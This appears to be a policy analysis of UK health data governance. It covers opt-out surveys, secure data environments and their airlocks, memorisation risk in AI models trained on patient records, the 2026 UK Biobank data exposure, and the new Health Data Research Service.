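Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026) describes a survey of 1,279 UK adults in May 2026. Among people who said they had opted out, 64% were confident that the NHS had strong protections for their data, compared with 52% of everyone surveyed. Understanding Patient Data concluded that opt-outs "do not neatly track opposition". That seems right, but the survey has the same problem as YouGov's. Of the people who were comfortable with the use of their data, 41% said they had opted out, which is far too many to be consistent with the official count, so some of them were probably mistaken.

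### The promised public discussions and reform

The weekend discussions Markham had promised Brine, which were to cover the FDP and opt-out reform, went ahead. Early in 2024 NHS England and the health department commissioned a research agency, Thinks Insight & Strategy, to run them. NHS England published the resulting report on the opt-out, *The opt out landscape and patient choice*, on 13 October 2025, more than a year after Markham left office. It presents the recommendations as the public's own and "not official government policy".

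The reform has not happened. In June 2026 the department was still directing patients to the same two opt-outs, the national one and the older "type 1" objection registered with a GP. Ministers are now planning a single patient record, which would bring together each person's clinical records. When an MP asked Gill that month what the government would do differently on privacy, she asked whether the question was about the opt-out, then said officials had started drafting some principles but "we do not know what it will look like".

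## Secure data environments, AI development and company access

Markham had larger ambitions for patient data than scheduling operations. On 19 December 2023 he told the Lords that AI "is only as good as the data that underlies it" and that the NHS's 50 million GP and hospital records were probably second to none. In the exchange, recorded by Parallel Parliament, he said the NHS was already using AI to read scans for cancer and strokes. He hoped researchers would one day use the records to find cures, perhaps even for dementia.

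In opposition he was more specific about what government should do. In November 2024 he argued that Britain could lay the foundations for "a Silicon Valley for the life sciences" if ministers set common standards for health data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024). Two months later he welcomed the Labour government's AI plan and said the state should use the data it holds to create the right datasets and leave the rest to businesses. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan Debate* (2025), he also asked what had happened to a programme to build health datasets for research that was running when he was a minister.

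The House of Lords Library reports that around 80% of patient data is not in a standard format, and much of it consists of notes, letters and images. Developers cannot easily train a model on records that each hospital keeps in its own way. Markham's argument for standards is therefore stronger than his repeated claim that Britain has the best health data in the world, and the two somewhat conflict, though Britain's data may be the most complete. He also warned in the November speech that the more data the public sector digitises, the more attractive a target it becomes for hackers.

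### How a secure data environment works

Suppose a company wants to train a model to spot early lung cancer on chest scans. In the past, a hospital might have removed the names and sent the company a copy, and patients would then have depended on the company to keep its promises. In a secure data environment (SDE), the scans stay in place and the company's engineers work on them there.

The company first applies for approval, explaining who will do the work and why. If it succeeds, staff prepare only the records the project needs, perhaps the scans and any later cancer diagnoses, and remove whatever identifies the patients. This takes some care with scans, because a name can be stored inside the image file or printed on the picture. The engineers then log in remotely and train the model on the environment's own computers. They submit anything they want to take away to an "airlock", where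 a person or a program checks that it contains nothing about individual patients.

NHS England runs a national SDE with hospital, prescription and death records. The company would probably need one of the ten regional SDEs, which also hold scans and genomic data. *Funding awarded for three national health data transformation projects* (Allen, 2026) describes a similar, real project. Its researchers plan to link scans with patient records in the South West's SDE and use automated image analysis to help surgeons plan operations.

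The airlock works well for small outputs. If a researcher wants to take out a table of survival rates, a checker can read it in a minute and blank out any figure that refers to only one or two people. A trained model is a file of millions or billions of numbers, which nobody can check by reading. Most of those numbers capture general patterns, but models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Someone who has the file may be able to work out that a particular patient's scan was used, or even recover some of it. Testers can try to do this before releasing the model, but if they fail, another method might still work.

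*Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, proposes keeping AI models inside the secure data environments where they are built. Developers would test a model there and take out only what they had learned, for example that dexamethasone helps certain groups of patients more than others. A doctor can read and challenge a finding like that, whereas the group calls a large model a "multi-gigabyte blob which may include patient data".

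This is a sensible rule for research, but it does not help much with the lung cancer model, because the model itself is the product. A hospital that wants to use it must either have a copy or send its patients' scans into the environment. The risk also depends on the model. A narrow one that gives a yes or no answer about a scan probably reveals much less than a large one trained on whole medical histories.

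medConfidential is most worried about the large kind. It criticises Foresight, a project to train a model on the de-identified records of 57 million people inside NHS England's SDE. By the group's account, the project came to a halt for breaking the rules before the team had asked to take anything out, so the team's public claims of success had no released results behind them. The group is a hostile witness. Even on its account, though, the model never left, which is what an SDE is for. The failure was in deciding what the researchers could do once they were inside.

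### The UK Biobank exposure

When UK Biobank opened its data to researchers in 2012, it let them download de-identified copies and relied on a contract that required them to delete the data when their project ended. It launched an online platform in 2021 and required almost all researchers to use it in 2024, when engineers blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still download their results, which they needed for publication. But UK Biobank had no airlock, so nobody checked whether the files they downloaded contained participants' records.

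On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer individual-level records. One seller claimed to have data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses.

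UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's findings in June. Two of the listings were traced to approved projects at Chinese hospitals, where a postgraduate researcher at one and a temporary employee at the other had each used a colleague's login without being registered to use the data. The third case is still unresolved, because a screenshot in the listing matched a project at a Beijing hospital, while the dataset that investigators later obtained matched one led from Shanghai. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the records before exporting them from the platform.

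A minister had told the Commons that this was "a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation. The hospitals were accredited, but at least two of the people who took the data were not.

Alibaba removed the listings with help from the British and Chinese governments, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. It banned the hospitals it held responsible and closed the platform to researchers everywhere. The committee said the platform would stay shut until staff could check outputs, by hand at first and with an automated system from early 2027. It also recommended a dedicated security team, audits to check that researchers had deleted old downloads, and outside research into re-identification that accounts for the next generation of AI.

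The committee apologised for UK Biobank's slowness in policing how researchers used the data. NHS England and the government had also known about the missing check. In 2025 they agreed with UK Biobank to keep GP data off the platform until the check was in place, but other health records remained there without it. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, told the Lords that on 26 January, eleven weeks before the anonymous email, the government had asked for an airlock (Westminster Brief, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026).

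The report has limits. The committee relied on the hospitals' own explanations, most of which it could not verify, and several of its members already chaired or sat on other UK Biobank committees. Its scope was also narrow, and medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* complains that the terms of reference excluded more than 500 other occasions on which participants' data had reached the internet. Lord Clement-Jones gave peers a lower figure, quoting an Oxford academic who had counted 198 exposures since the previous summer. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but April's listings were clearly not an isolated case. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* notes that the *Guardian* had reported repeated exposures just over a month earlier.

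Few participants complained. By 22 May, UK Biobank had received 1,716 calls and emails about the incident, out of about 425,000 participants it could still contact. That is encouraging for UK Biobank, but NHS patients may be less forgiving, because they are included unless they opt out, whereas UK Biobank's participants volunteered for research.

### Markham's response

Markham spoke first for the opposition when the Lords discussed the breach on 28 April. He said the central issue was the country's ability to defend itself against cyber attacks, which was an odd description because no hacker was involved. He made a much better practical point when he argued that the system itself should stop users from downloading data. "It is not enough simply to tell users not to download data", he said in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). Vallance agreed, and the oversight committee later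 recommended the same thing.

Markham then presented the NHS as the example to follow. He said he knew from his time as health minister that the NHS did not let customers copy its data to their own computers. They had to analyse it in a sectioned-off area of the NHS's servers, "so these types of breaches cannot take place".

That is a fair description of how an SDE should work. In its *Secure Data Environment survey*, which closed in October 2026, the NHS also assures patients that approved users cannot take data out of the regional SDEs. But if Lord Allan was right in May 2024 about the older systems still in use, the description did not fit all NHS data even when Markham was a minister.

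UK Biobank is a counterexample, since NHS England is one of the bodies that supply it with participants' health records. Even if the NHS blocks every download from its own computers, its data can still leave through an organisation it has given a copy to. Vallance was more careful than Markham, telling peers that most British research databases, and "probably all of them" apart from UK Biobank, used secure platforms.

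Even a complete SDE would not have kept out the postgraduate with a borrowed login. An airlock should have prevented the export of 500,000 people's records, but it could not have stopped someone from reading them on screen or photographing a few. It also does not protect copies that researchers already have. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, had used UK Biobank data to develop AI that detects an irregular heartbeat. He told the Lords that his team deleted its copy when it published in 2020, but that other researchers had put data on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and left it there when they changed jobs. Vallance said UK Biobank was asking all institutions to confirm that they had deleted their downloads, and would restore access only once they had proved it.

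Markham's other example came from ordinary care, where neither an SDE nor the opt-out would have helped. In 2024 hackers attacked an organisation that tested blood in London. Markham was "amazed" to learn that it received patients' names with their samples, when he thought a reference number would have been enough. He was more surprised that it had kept some data for five, ten or fifteen years and seemed to have no policy for deleting it.

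The principle is sound because hackers cannot steal data an organisation does not hold. A laboratory might need to keep some data, since names help staff to catch mislabelled samples and doctors need old results for comparison, but that hardly justifies keeping all of it indefinitely. Markham had been the minister responsible for NHS technology for well over a year when he discovered this practice. He proposed a review of what NHS bodies and their contractors stored, but an election followed soon afterwards. In April 2026 he asked Vallance whether the review had ever happened, and Vallance did not say.

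Clement-Jones pressed the minister on whether buyers could work out who the participants were. He argued that AI and social media had made this far easier than when UK Biobank began collecting data, and asked if the government had a plan to deal with large-scale re-identification. Another peer cited an example from Sam Smith of medConfidential. Wes Streeting, the former health secretary, had a kidney removed in 2021, and Smith said that knowing the week of the operation would be enough to find everything else about him in the data. The peer said she did not know whether this was true.

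Vallance accepted that matching large datasets could bring someone "close to identification" and called this a very real risk, though he later said the probability was low. Tarassenko, himself a UK Biobank participant, agreed that it was low. UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which an outsider identified a participant without that participant's help. That is some reassurance, but people who identify a stranger from stolen data are unlikely to report it. Landray trusted the legal ban on such matching, but the ban is a weak deterrent to an anonymous buyer on a Chinese website.

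### What companies may do, and what they pay

The NHS lists drug companies among the users of its regional SDEs, alongside universities, charities and councils. The purpose matters most. In December 2023 Markham told peers that he wanted the data used only for purposes that would improve health outcomes. That would rule out an insurer using the data to identify customers to avoid, but it would allow a company to train its lung cancer model on NHS scans and sell the product back to the NHS.

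The public is wary of company access to patient data. In a briefing for a Lords debate scheduled for 10 September 2026, the House of Lords Library cites NHS England research from 2024 in which people trusted the NHS most with patient data, then medical charities and universities, and drug and technology companies least. Most people support using the data to improve care, but many worry about companies' motives. An SDE can ease fears that a company will lose patients' records, but it does little to address objections to companies making money from them.

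Markham promised a "massive benefit to patients, the NHS and the UK economy" from his life sciences Silicon Valley, but he did not say how the NHS would get its share. His Labour successors have not been much clearer. According to a Digital Health story carried by Mediformatica, the health minister Zubir Ahmed said in December 2025 that the UK should use its new research service for the "benefit of the Treasury coffers", but money that goes to the Treasury does not necessarily reach the hospitals that collected the data.

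Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, wanted the law to treat valuable public datasets as sovereign assets that the country would control and make available on its own terms. Tarassenko signed her amendment to the data bill in early 2025 and spoke in support of it with NHS data in mind. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, he points to the government's new AI plan and to Stargate, a huge American AI project announced at the White House that January, as important developments since peers last considered the bill.

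The proposal makes most sense for AI. A company that has trained its model and taken it away may not need the records again, whereas a drug company may return to them for study after study. The NHS is in the strongest position to bargain before it grants access, and Markham's plan to let business lead could waste that advantage.

UK Biobank's experience, however, supports low charges. Vallance said its principle was to give researchers access without charging them much, and another peer credited it with 18,000 papers by 22,000 researchers in 60 countries. Higher charges might have raised more money but led to fewer discoveries. Charging companies more than universities is an obvious compromise, although the two often work together.

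### The Health Data Research Service

In 2024 the Sudlow review, an independent study of the UK's health data, recommended a national service for researchers. Ministers announced the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) on 7 April 2025, with up to £500 million from the government and £100 million from Wellcome, a medical research charity. The HDRS is a government-owned company, according to Parallel Parliament's *Health Data Research Service* (2026). Its chair is Baroness Blackwood, who complained to ministers in 2024 about the thousands of separate data controllers.

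The Health Data Research Service (HDRS) is meant to let researchers apply for data in one place, under standard agreements, instead of through separate negotiations. They would work in one of several secure environments, where they could study GP, hospital, prescription and death records together, and eventually scans, laboratory results and genomic data too. The service is for research and does not supply records for direct care. In its life sciences plan, the government promises that HDRS will be "AI-ready" and attract investment in AI, which is close to what Markham had been asking for.

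In *Health Data Research Service*, NHS England promises that the first services will open by the end of 2026. It also promises policy principles on privacy that the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) must meet. On 6 December, HDRS announced £7.2 million for eleven projects, just over 1% of its maximum funding. In one, a team led by University College London will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records. In another, fourteen hospitals will compare children's treatments and prepare for a national network of secure data environments for paediatric data. HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) says researchers will analyse the data in secure environments, and lists 43 more technology projects across the UK.

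These are useful projects, but HDRS still described itself as "being built", with less than four weeks of the year left. medConfidential points out that HDRS has funding for only five years. That may be enough to build the service, but somebody will have to pay for its security for as long as it holds patients' data.
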